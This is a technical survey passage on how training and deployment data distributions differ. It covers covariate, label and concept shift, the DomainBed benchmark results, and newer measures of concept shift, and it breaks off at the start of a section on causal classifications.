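# How training and deployment data can differ: the Ye et al. (2022) framework and other classifications of distribution shift

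## What a distribution shift is and why researchers sort shifts into types

A distribution shift is a statistical difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model is later applied to. In a typical medical example, a model learns to detect tumours in tissue images from a few hospitals, and then another hospital, whose equipment stains tissue differently, starts using it. The same kinds of tumours look different in the new images, so the model's accuracy may fall.

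Such differences take many forms, and researchers have several schemes for sorting them into types. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2022, proposed a scheme with two dimensions. "Diversity shift" means, roughly, that one collection contains features the other lacks. "Correlation shift" means that both contain the same features, but the features go with different labels. Other schemes sort shifts by which probability changes, by cause, or by named attributes such as colour or hospital. All of these schemes use a few ideas from probability.

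### Training and test distributions

In supervised learning each example is a pair: an input $x$, such as an image, and a label $y$, such as "dog". The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of each pair. A model $f$ turns inputs into predicted labels, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong one prediction is. What a developer wants to keep low is the risk, meaning the average loss over the whole distribution. Nobody has the whole distribution, only $n$ examples from it, so ordinary training minimises the average loss on those examples instead:

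$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the baseline that any specialised method has to beat. When the examples come from several sources, ERM pools them.

A low average loss on the training examples is good evidence of a low loss on future examples only if all of them are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, report that the machine-learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani called it "the big lie in machine learning". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that it can't be tested in any case where someone relies on it.

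A distribution shift is any violation of the assumption that training and test data are identically distributed, so that $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq p_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. No method can handle every shift this definition allows, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives two reasons. If the test data bear no resemblance to the training data, no model can succeed. Even among shifts that a model could handle, it is hard for one model to handle all of them at once. Researchers therefore have to assume that something stays fixed between training and test, and types of shift are largely defined by what stays fixed.

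The algebra of probability offers two natural ways to split a joint distribution into parts:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The first version describes drawing an input and then a label for it, and the second describes drawing a label and then an input for it. Both are always true, but they suggest different things to hold constant. For example, suppose a medical test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. In a population where 10% are sick, a positive result means a 50% chance of illness. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, the same result means a 90% chance. The test's behaviour, $p(x\mid y)$, is the same in both places, but $p(y)$ is different, which changes $p(y\mid x)$ as well. The classical types, covariate, label and concept shift, differ in which of these factors changes.

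Shifts also differ in whether they stay within the support of the training distribution, the set of values it can produce with more than zero probability. Some shifts only make familiar inputs more or less common, while others introduce inputs from outside the support, where the training data do not directly constrain the model's behaviour. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a predictor to generalise beyond the combined supports of its training sources.

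An environment, or domain, is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. Knowing which environment each example came from can reveal which patterns are stable across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind the cow in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which suggests that it is spurious, meaning that it holds in training but not in general. Pooling the pictures hides this variation. Similar information was lost in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

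### Generalising, adapting and flagging

Researchers use the phrase "out-of-distribution" for several tasks, and results for one do not carry over to another.

In domain generalisation, the developer has labelled examples from several environments but none from the environment where the model will be tested. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer also has unlabelled examples from the test environment, such as scans from the new hospital without diagnoses. These help because they show how $p(x)$ has changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds that, under covariate shift, adaptation assumes the new inputs overlap with the old ones, while generalisation treats the new inputs as entirely unknown.

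In out-of-distribution detection, the system should notice an unfamiliar input and decline to classify it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes this task from adaptation and generalisation by the classes involved. In adaptation and generalisation, the set of classes stays the same and the model must classify inputs correctly, whereas detection commonly deals with classes the model has never had, like a dinosaur shown to a classifier that knows only ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

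A model can still be right about an unfamiliar input. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives an example in which a moderate change in brightness cut a classifier's accuracy by about 13% but left more than 80% of its answers correct. It is not obvious whether a detector should flag those images. Ye and colleagues study generalisation, which concerns how often a model will be right when it must answer.

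### PACS and Colored MNIST

Two image datasets turn up again and again in this literature, and they could hardly be less alike.

In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced the PACS benchmark because they thought existing ones were too easy. Those benchmarks consisted of photographs from different cameras or collections, and modern networks could already handle much of the difference between them. PACS has four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) and seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Researchers train a model on three styles and test it on all of the fourth. They repeat this for each style and usually report the average of the four accuracies. Li and colleagues found that moving to an unseen style lowered accuracy by 20.2% on average, compared with 10.0% for VLCS, an older benchmark of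 four photo collections.

The table shows the number of images in each style, as reported in *Fuse and Attend* (2022), and the accuracy of plain pooled training when that style is unseen. The 2017 results come from AlexNet, an early deep network, and the 2021 results from the larger ResNet-50.

| Unseen style | Images | Li and colleagues, AlexNet | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
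| Photo | 1,670 | 87.7% | 97.2% |
| Art painting | 2,048 | 63.3% | 84.7% |
| Cartoon | 2,344 | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 54.1% | 79.3% |
| Average | | 67.1% | 85.5% |

Photos are by far the easiest style. A likely reason is that both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the "unseen" style was not really unseen. Larger pretraining sets make it even more doubtful that a test style is unseen. In a breakdown by PACS style, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) lists an average of 97.0% for OpenCLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images from the web, without any training on PACS, compared with 85.2% for ERM.

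In PACS, the style of the pictures changes. A sketch of a giraffe is still labelled "giraffe", but it has no coat pattern, colour or savannah background.

Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made to illustrate spurious correlations, changes nothing about the look of the pictures. The construction goes as follows:

1. Give each digit image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
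2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model must predict.
3. Choose a colour code by copying the final label and then flipping it with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The design depends on the label noise in step 2. Without it, the digit's shape would predict the label perfectly, and a model would gain nothing by using colour. With it, shape predicts the label correctly at best 75% of the time, while colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Colour is therefore the better predictor during training, but it is correct only 10% of the time at test.

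A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same kind of network trained on grey images, where it could not use colour, scored 73.0% at test. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, scored 66.9%. IRM is designed to find a representation of the data for which the same classifier is the best choice in every training environment. Colour fails that condition because its reliability differs between the two training environments.

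In Colored MNIST, red and green digits appear in all three environments, so the test data contain no new kinds of image. In PACS, the test pictures are of a new kind, but the labelling rule stays the same. The term "distribution shift" applies to both cases but doesn't distinguish between them.

### The DomainBed result

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, most with reported gains over earlier ones, but they had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bed, DomainBed, to compare the methods on equal terms. They included ERM and thirteen specialised methods, seven image datasets (PACS and Colored MNIST among them) and three rules for model selection. They tried 20 random settings for each method and each unseen environment, repeated the study three times, and trained 58,000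 models.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. They used three rules for model selection. "Training-domain validation" picks the model that does best on held-out data from the training environments. "Leave-one-domain-out" picks the settings that do best on a training environment left out of training. The "oracle" rule uses data from the test environment itself, which they do not consider a valid way to run a benchmark.

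| Selection rule | ERM, average of 7 datasets | Best specialised method | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Oracle | 68.7% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

In all three rows the best specialised method is CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the model's internal features across environments. Its 1.8-point lead in the middle row is an exception to the one-point claim. Even that is presumably a smaller gain than researchers had hoped for from a decade of work, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

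Part of the explanation is that their ERM baseline was strong. Using ResNet-50 instead of the smaller ResNet-18 added 3.7 points by itself, more than any specialised method did. Many of the competing methods also reduce to ERM at some setting, so careful tuning brings their scores closer to ERM's.

The last two columns show that IRM beats ERM by almost ten points on Colored MNIST under the oracle rule, a lead that the average over seven datasets hides. Scores in both columns are lower than the figures of Arjovsky and colleagues might suggest because DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn and averages the results. Under training-domain validation IRM's lead nearly vanishes, as one would expect, because the validation data share the misleading colours and the rule therefore favours models that rely on colour. In the 2020 preprint of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark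 that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets where the environment affects the true mapping from image to label, but they did not pursue this as an explanation.

Later work has mostly confirmed the basic finding. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ERM further and outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, still call the strength of ERM "a persistent puzzle". They attribute it to the standard benchmarks, where a single classifier can do well in every environment, so pooling the data loses nothing.

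*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal et al., 2021) compared 19 methods, using more than 85,000 trained models, and found real progress over ERM. This study and DomainBed disagree less than their abstracts suggest. The gains that Wiles and colleagues stress came from pretraining and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and the ERM in DomainBed already had both on its photographic datasets. Wiles and colleagues also found that specialised methods helped on some datasets and some shifts, but that it was hard to tell in advance which method would help where.

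### What a classification is for

That last finding is the practical reason for sorting shifts. If methods help on some shifts and not on others, a developer who knows the type of shift could choose a method before spending money on training. Ye and colleagues recommend investigating the shift before designing the algorithm, and they attribute the DomainBed puzzle to benchmarks that each contain mainly one of their two types of shift. The value of their recommendation depends on how well the type of shift predicts which method will work, which has to be tested by experiment.

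Classifications also help researchers design tests. Six of the seven DomainBed datasets vary the images but keep the labelling rule the same, so a method designed for reversed correlations can improve the average score only a little, even if it handles them well. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend testing every new method on datasets with both types of shift.

Sorting shifts into types also helps researchers diagnose why a model has failed when the cause isn't obvious. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. Its images look virtually the same to people as the originals, but networks do worse on them. Ye and colleagues compared the two datasets using their measurements and found a non-trivial degree of correlation shift. This suggests looking for features whose relation to the labels has changed before looking for unfamiliar kinds of image.

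## Classifying by which probability changes: covariate, label and concept shift

The best-known classification sorts shifts by which factor of the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ has changed. Much of its vocabulary goes back to *Dataset shift in machine learning* (Quiñonero-Candela et al., 2009), especially Amos Storkey's opening chapter. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to settle the definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, because researchers were using different names for the same shift and the same name for different shifts. For example, most used "covariate shift" for a change in $p(x)$ that leaves $p(y\mid x)$ alone, but Cieslak and Chawla had used it for a change in $p(y\mid x)$.

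### The three types

| Type | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | $p(x)$, according to some authors |

Storkey and Moreno-Torres et al. also tie covariate shift to problems where the inputs determine the label, and label shift to problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Later authors mostly use the formulas without this condition.

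Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the types with a single numerical input and two classes, 0 and 1. In training, the inputs form two clusters, centred on −2 and 2, and the label switches from 0 to 1 at an input of around zero.

- Under covariate shift, the clusters move to −1 and 1. The label still switches at zero, so the rule is the same, but more of the inputs now lie close to the boundary.
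- Under label shift, each class keeps its own cluster, but class 1 grows from 50% of the examples to 70%.
- Under concept shift, the clusters stay where they were, but label 1 now applies only between −2 and 2. The new boundaries cut both clusters down the middle, so a model that learned the old rule is right only about half the time.

They define concept shift as a change in $p(y\mid x)$ with $p(x)$ fixed or, where the label causes the inputs, a change in $p(x\mid y)$ with $p(y)$ fixed. They thought the remaining cases, in which both factors change, were rarer than the others and impossible to solve.

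### What each type allows a developer to correct

Under covariate shift, a developer can estimate the test loss from training examples by giving them different weights. The derivation takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of the test joint distribution to the training one. This ratio depends only on $x$, because $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both distributions and cancels. Suppose night-time photographs make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the test data, and the two datasets are otherwise alike. Each night-time photograph then has a weight of 5, and each daytime photograph has a weight of 5/9. Training on the weighted loss, or using it to choose between models, approximates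 training or choosing on the test distribution.

The weights depend only on inputs, so the developer needs no test labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of credit scoring. A lender learns whether people repay only if it approved their loans, but it keeps every application. It can train a second classifier to predict approval from the application, then weight each approved applicant by one over the predicted probability of approval. This works if approval depends only on the application's contents. The probabilities must also be accurate, and some common classifiers produce probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

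The method fails when the training data contain no examples of some kind of input, because the weight then has a zero in the denominator. A lender that automatically rejects everyone below a certain income has no data to correct for them. A small denominator is also a problem, because the estimate then depends on a handful of examples. If night photographs made up only 0.1% of the training data but half of the deployment data, each one in the training data would count 500 times.

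Covariate shift also may not need correcting at all. If $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed, a model that has learned it accurately everywhere is still right. Weighting helps when the model is too simple, or the data too few, to learn $p(y\mid x)$ accurately everywhere, because it then matters where the model makes its errors. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) quotes a comment by Storkey that seems to express a similar reservation, that work on covariate shift points to a computational benefit and not a fundamental one for modelling.

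Under label shift the weights depend on the label instead, and the developer can correct the model's predictions without retraining it:

$$p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)=\frac{w(y)\,p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}w(y')\,p_{\text{train}}(y'\mid x)},\qquad w(y)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

The effect can be modest. In another example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the classes are centred on −1.5 and 1.5, each with variance 0.5, and class 1 grows from 50% to 80% of the data. The best boundary moves from 0 to about −0.23. By the formula for the normal distribution, a model that keeps the old boundary misclassifies 1.7% of examples, compared with 1.3% for the new one.

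This kind of correction doesn't work for concept shift. If $p(x)$ is fixed, the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, so unlabelled data can't reveal the shift. The developer needs labelled examples from the new environment, or outside knowledge of how the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

### A disease that becomes more common

These types can be hard to tell apart, as the medical test from the previous section shows. The test is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 people before and after the share of sick people rises from 10% to 50%.

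| | 10% sick | 50% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive test | 90 | 450 |
| Sick, negative test | 10 | 50 |
| Healthy, positive test | 90 | 50 |
| Healthy, negative test | 810 | 450 |
| Share with a positive test | 18% | 50% |
| Chance of disease after a positive test | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of disease after a negative test | 1.2% | 10% |

This is label shift, because the accuracy of the test, $p(x\mid y)$, has not changed. But the share of positive results has risen from 18% to 50%, so $p(x)$ has changed too, and someone who only looked at the test results might call it covariate shift. Many authors would also call the change in $p(y\mid x)$ a concept shift. The joint distribution can be written as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$ or as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and a change in one factor of the first will usually change both factors of the second.

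Suppose that a hospital sees the rise in positive tests but doesn't know who is sick. If it assumes covariate shift, it keeps the old chances of disease, 50% after a positive test and 1.2% after a negative one, and concludes that 25.6% of its patients are sick. If it assumes label shift, it finds the prevalence $\pi$ at which half the tests would be positive by solving $0.9\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.5$, which gives $\pi=50\%$. Both answers fit the observed test results perfectly. Tasche (2023) points out that estimating class proportions from unlabelled test data is in general an ill-posed problem, because different joint distributions can have the same $p(x)$. The developer therefore has to assume which type of shift has occurred.

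With more complicated inputs there is no simple equation to solve, but an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm can find the new class proportions under label shift. In the medical example it works as follows:

1. Start with the old prevalence, 10%.
2. Use the current prevalence to compute each patient's chance of disease, given the test result.
3. Take the average of these chances as the new prevalence, and return to step 2.

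The estimates rise from 10% to 25.6%, 39.6%, 46.2% and 48.6%, approaching 50%. The first round gives the same answer as the covariate-shift assumption because it still uses the old chances of disease. Tasche extends the algorithm from classes to numerical labels and proves, under mild conditions, that no round worsens the fit to the observed inputs, though not that the fit ever becomes exact.

The hospital wouldn't have to choose if its test were perfect. A positive result would then mean disease at any prevalence, so both $p(x\mid y)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ would stay fixed. As the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out, covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input determines the label. The chapter adds that methods for label shift are then often the better choice, because they work with labels, which are much simpler than images. Ordinary object recognition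 is close to this case. If the share of dogs in a collection of clear photographs rises from half to 80%, and the dogs and the other animals look the same as before, the collection has undergone both shifts.

### Conflicting definitions

The attempt to standardise the terms has only partly worked, and recent papers from applied fields still disagree about what label shift holds fixed and whether concept shift requires $p(x)$ to stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews ways for machines such as self-driving cars to detect unfamiliar conditions. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) studies software that predicts whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement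 Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) studies traffic lights controlled by neural networks.

| Source | Label shift holds fixed | Concept shift requires a fixed $p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues | $p(x\mid y)$ | Yes, where inputs determine labels |
| Hodge and colleagues | $p(x\mid y)$ | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | $p(x\mid y)$ | Yes |
| Taschin and colleagues | $p(y\mid x)$ | No |

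Tasche (2026) uses the standard definition of label shift, in which $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, treat concept shift as any difference in $p(y\mid x)$, whether or not $p(x)$ also changes.

The disagreement about label shift seems to come from a mistake. If $p(y\mid x)$ is fixed, then $p(y)$ can change only if $p(x)$ does, because $p(y)$ is the average of $p(y\mid x)$ over the inputs. "Label shift" as Taschin and colleagues define it is therefore a covariate shift that also changes the proportions of the labels, and it excludes the medical example. Raschka gives the same definition in *Machine Learning Q and AI* and illustrates it with a spam filter trained on 50% spam and used where 10% of messages are spam. If a message's wording is equally common in spam and in ordinary mail, its chance of being spam was 50%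 in training and is 10% in use, so $p(y\mid x)$ has changed, which contradicts the definition. The mistake is easy to make, and even Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who define label shift correctly in the body of their paper, write $p(y\mid x)$ for $p(x\mid y)$ when they restate the definition in their conclusion.

Hodge and colleagues give the standard formula for label shift, but their example is a new class that appears after training. The standard correction can't handle a new class, because $p_{\text{train}}(y)$ is zero, so the weight $p_{\text{test}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$ is undefined.

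Whether concept shift requires a fixed $p(x)$ is more a matter of convention, but it affects how some shifts are classified. Colored MNIST, the dataset of red and green digits, is the standard example of a reversed correlation. In its second training environment, 70% of the 7s are red, and a red 7 has the label 1 with a probability of 96%. In the test environment, 30% of the 7s are red, and a red 7 has the label 1 with a probability of only 25%, so both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ have changed. Under the looser definition, this is an extreme concept shift. Under the strict definition for problems where inputs determine labels, it is not a concept shift and falls into the leftover category that Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought rare and unsolvable.

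Real changes seldom fit the strict version either. Taschin and colleagues describe how the same queue of cars at a junction can develop differently over the next few minutes once traffic patterns in the area have changed. The system sees the queue but not where the drivers are going. However, the new traffic patterns are likely to change the queues as well.

Lee and colleagues adopt the strict definition of concept drift, but their experiment can't separate it from covariate shift. They trained models on one school year and tested them on later ones, between 2019 and 2024. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC fell by about 0.03 for the most stable model and 0.17 for the least stable, which they attribute to concept drift. Over the same period, the share of correct answers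 fell from 72.8% to 66.0%, so the label distribution had changed too. Label shift alone would not have lowered AUC, because it doesn't change the distribution of scores within each class. But covariate shift, such as a different mix of students or exercises, could have lowered it.

In the rest of this report, concept shift means any change in $p(y\mid x)$, whether or not $p(x)$ also changes. By this definition, the medical example is both a label shift and a concept shift.

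### Covariate and label shift together

Many changes involve both the inputs and the labels. A hospital might see more of a disease and also start to admit older patients. Factorizable joint shift is a type that covers such combinations. He and colleagues proposed it, and Tasche gives a general treatment. It requires the ratio of the two joint distributions to split into a factor for the input and a factor for the label:

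$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}=a(x)\,b(y)$$

If $b(y)$ is always 1, this is covariate shift, and if $a(x)$ is always 1, it is label shift. Any sequence of covariate and label shifts produces a ratio of this form because the weights multiply. Conversely, Dong and colleagues observed that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

In the medical example, suppose that after the disease has spread to half the population, half of the people with negative tests stop coming to the clinic, whether or not they are sick. Of the original 1,000 people, 500 with positive tests and 250 with negative tests remain, and 475 of these 750 are sick. Among these patients, the test now seems to detect 94.7% of the sick and to clear only 81.8% of the healthy, so $p(x\mid y)$ is no longer fixed. The chance of disease after a positive test is 90%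 instead of the original 50%, so $p(y\mid x)$ isn't fixed either, and the change is neither purely covariate shift nor purely label shift.

What survives is a regularity in the odds. After a positive test, the odds of disease have gone from 1:1 to 9:1. After a negative test they have gone from 1:81 to 1:9. Both have grown by a factor of nine. For two classes, Tasche's formula for $p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$ implies that this happens in every factorizable joint shift:

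$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(y=1\mid x)}{p_{\text{test}}(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{b(1)}{b(0)}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{train}}(y=1\mid x)}{p_{\text{train}}(y=0\mid x)}$$

Covariate and label shifts can change the odds of a label given the input, but only by the same factor for every input. In Colored MNIST, the odds that a red 7 has the label 1 fall by a factor of 81 between the second training environment and the test environment, from 27:1 to 1:3, while the odds for a green 7 rise by a factor of 81, from 1:3 to 27:1. No sequence of covariate and label shifts can therefore turn the training data into the test data, so methods that correct only for those two shifts can't solve the problem.

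Factorizable joint shift is harder to use than either of its parts because, with unlabelled test data, many combinations of $a(x)$ and $b(y)$ can fit the same inputs. The developer therefore needs a further constraint. Tasche considers the constraint that $b(y)$ equals the actual ratio of the class proportions, which allows the EM algorithm to be used. That constraint is false in the extended medical example, where two thirds of the patients have positive tests. The algorithm would estimate from this that 71% of the patients are sick, but the true figure is 63%.

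Tasche also assumes that anything possible in the test data is possible in the training data, and calls this rather strong. PACS violates the assumption when a network is trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, because the training distribution contains no sketches.

### Concept shift where the supports do not overlap

Chen and Xia (ICML 2026) argue that the usual definition of concept shift gives no determinate value when the test data contain new kinds of input.

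Earlier theory measured concept shift by comparing the labelling rule of the training distribution, $f_{\text{train}}$, with that of the test distribution, $f_{\text{test}}$, and averaging the difference over the inputs. A bound from Zhao and colleagues (2019), for example, limits the test error to the sum of the training error, a measure of the change in $p(x)$, and the smaller of these two averages:

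$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{train}}}\big|f_{\text{train}}(x)-f_{\text{test}}(x)\big|\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\big|f_{\text{train}}(x)-f_{\text{test}}(x)\big|$$

The second average requires the value of $f_{\text{train}}$ at test inputs. But the joint distribution determines $p(y\mid x)$ only where $p(x)$ is above zero. Elsewhere, the conditional probability can be any number between 0 and 1 without contradicting the training distribution. If sketches never occur in training, the training distribution doesn't determine their labels, so the average over sketches can take almost any value. The first average has the same problem if some training inputs never occur at test. Other fields avoid this by assuming that the supports overlap, as importance weighting does.

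One could reasonably say that PACS has no concept shift, because people have a labelling rule that covers both photographs and sketches. They would label a sketch of a giraffe "giraffe" whatever the training data contain. But this rule comes from outside the two distributions, and Chen and Xia are right that nobody could estimate it for sketches from photographs alone.

They propose to compare labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. To decide which inputs to compare, they use optimal transport, a way of matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. Imagine the training distribution as a pile of earth that has to take the shape of the test distribution. A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much earth goes from each training input $x$ to each test input $x'$, and the cost is the amount moved times the distance $d(x,x')$. The covariate shift is the cost of the best plan,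 plus a penalty:

$$S_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\gamma}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\big[d(x,x')\big]+\beta\,H(\gamma)\Big\}$$

Here $H(\gamma)$ is the relative entropy between the plan and a completely random matching. The penalty favours plans that spread the earth out somewhat, and any $\beta$ above zero guarantees that there is only one best plan, $\gamma^*$. The concept shift is then the average difference between the labels of the inputs that this plan matches:

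$$S_{\text{cpt}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma^*}\Big[W_1\big(p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x),\,p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the transport cost without the penalty. For yes-or-no labels it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Every $x$ in this formula comes from the training distribution and every $x'$ from the test distribution, so both conditional probabilities are defined even if the supports don't overlap. The formula reduces to the old definition if the two input distributions are identical, the labels are deterministic real numbers, and $\beta$ is zero.

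From these two quantities, Chen and Xia derive a limit on the test error:

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+L_h L'_{\ell}\,S_{\text{cov}}+L_{\ell}\,S_{\text{cpt}}$$

The constants $L$ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. $L_h$ is the limit for the model's output as its input changes, $L'_{\ell}$ for the loss as the output changes, and $L_{\ell}$ for the loss as the true label changes. The bound applies to noisy labels, numerical labels and many loss functions, whereas the bound of Zhao and colleagues covers only two-class problems with deterministic labels and absolute error.

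In the medical example, let the distance between a positive and a negative test be 1 and let $\beta$ be zero. Positive tests rise from 18% to 50%, so the best plan moves 32% of the people from "negative" to "positive" and leaves the others in place, which makes $S_{\text{cov}}$ 0.32. $S_{\text{cpt}}$, the average difference in the chance of disease between matched results, is 0.40. A model that predicts disease exactly when the test is positive has an error of 10% before and after the change. All the constants are 1, so the bound limits the new error to 0.10 + 0.32 + 0.40, or 82%, which is far above the actual 10%.

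### What the repair assumes

The amount of concept shift under the new definition depends on the distance $d$. Distances between raw images have little to do with their content, so for images Chen and Xia measure distance in a network's internal representation. The result then depends on the network as well as the data. If the network represents sketches of giraffes much as it represents photographs of giraffes, the plan will match the two and the measured concept shift will be small. If the network places the sketches near photographs of dogs instead, the plan will match giraffes to dogs and the measured concept shift will be large, even though the meaning of "giraffe" hasn't changed.

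Changes in class proportions also affect the measure. In the collection of clear photographs, the share of dogs went from 50% to 80%, so any plan has to move at least 30% of the total from another animal to a dog. If the distance between different labels is 1, $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is at least 0.3, even though $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed for any picture. $S_{\text{cpt}}$ therefore doesn't measure only concept shift in the classical sense, and a developer who finds a high value should check the class proportions before concluding that the labelling rule has changed. A positive $\beta$ adds a smaller distortion because it spreads the plan's matches, so the plan can match inputs with different labels even when the two distributions are identical.

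Estimating the measures requires labelled data from the test environment:

$$\hat{S}_{\text{cpt}}=\sum_{i,j}\hat\gamma^*_{ij}\,d(y_i,y'_j)$$

The sum runs over all pairs of a training example $i$ and a test example $j$, and $\hat\gamma^*_{ij}$ is the amount that the estimated plan moves between them. The method can help to explain a failure once some test labels are available, but a developer who has only unlabelled data can't use it as a warning. It also compares individual labels, so random label noise looks like concept shift. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is zero when labels are deterministic and is otherwise limited by the noise that no model could predict. In Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are deliberately flipped, the bias need not be small.

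Estimating the covariate shift poses a separate problem. In many dimensions, two samples from the same distribution can look far apart because the points are sparse. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distance between the halves, and subtracting this background distance from the distance between training and test data. They prove that both estimators converge as the samples grow, apart from the bias due to noisy labels, if the samples are independent and come from distributions without heavy tails. For the concept-shift estimator, they also assume that the labels are bounded and that $p(y\mid x)$ changes smoothly with $x$.

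### Measurements on Colored MNIST and PACS

Chen and Xia tested the bound on both datasets using networks from DomainBed, with a small convolutional network for Colored MNIST and the larger ResNet-50 for PACS. They compared ERM with CORAL and with MMD, another method that makes internal features more alike across environments. They chose settings from 20 random trials by training-domain validation. During training, they computed the bound every 100 steps on Colored MNIST and every 20 on PACS, and plotted it against the test error.

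On Colored MNIST, the bound closely followed the test error. CORAL and MMD tended to have smaller bounds and lower errors than ERM, which Chen and Xia attribute to reduced covariate shift. This is a little surprising, because the dataset's main difficulty is a reversed correlation between colour and label. Colour and label may be so closely linked in training that making the features similar across environments also makes the network rely less on colour, but the experiment doesn't test this.

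On PACS the bound was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the test error within each run. Some of that agreement probably arises because the bound includes the training error, which normally falls along with the test error as a network learns to recognise the objects.

The clearest case of concept shift in Chen and Xia's experiments comes from a public competition to predict how well enzymes withstand heat. Thousands of participants struggled to make predictions for unfamiliar families of enzymes. Chen and Xia trained a small network on 60 families and computed the bound for 120 others, using 20 measured features instead of a learned representation. The bound was only slightly above the actual error for most families, and its largest component was the difference in how features relate to stability. They attribute the participants' difficulty mainly to concept shift. However, a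 difference in average temperature between families would also raise $S_{\text{cpt}}$, just as a difference in class proportions would in a classification task.

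## Classifying by cause: which part of the data-generating process changed

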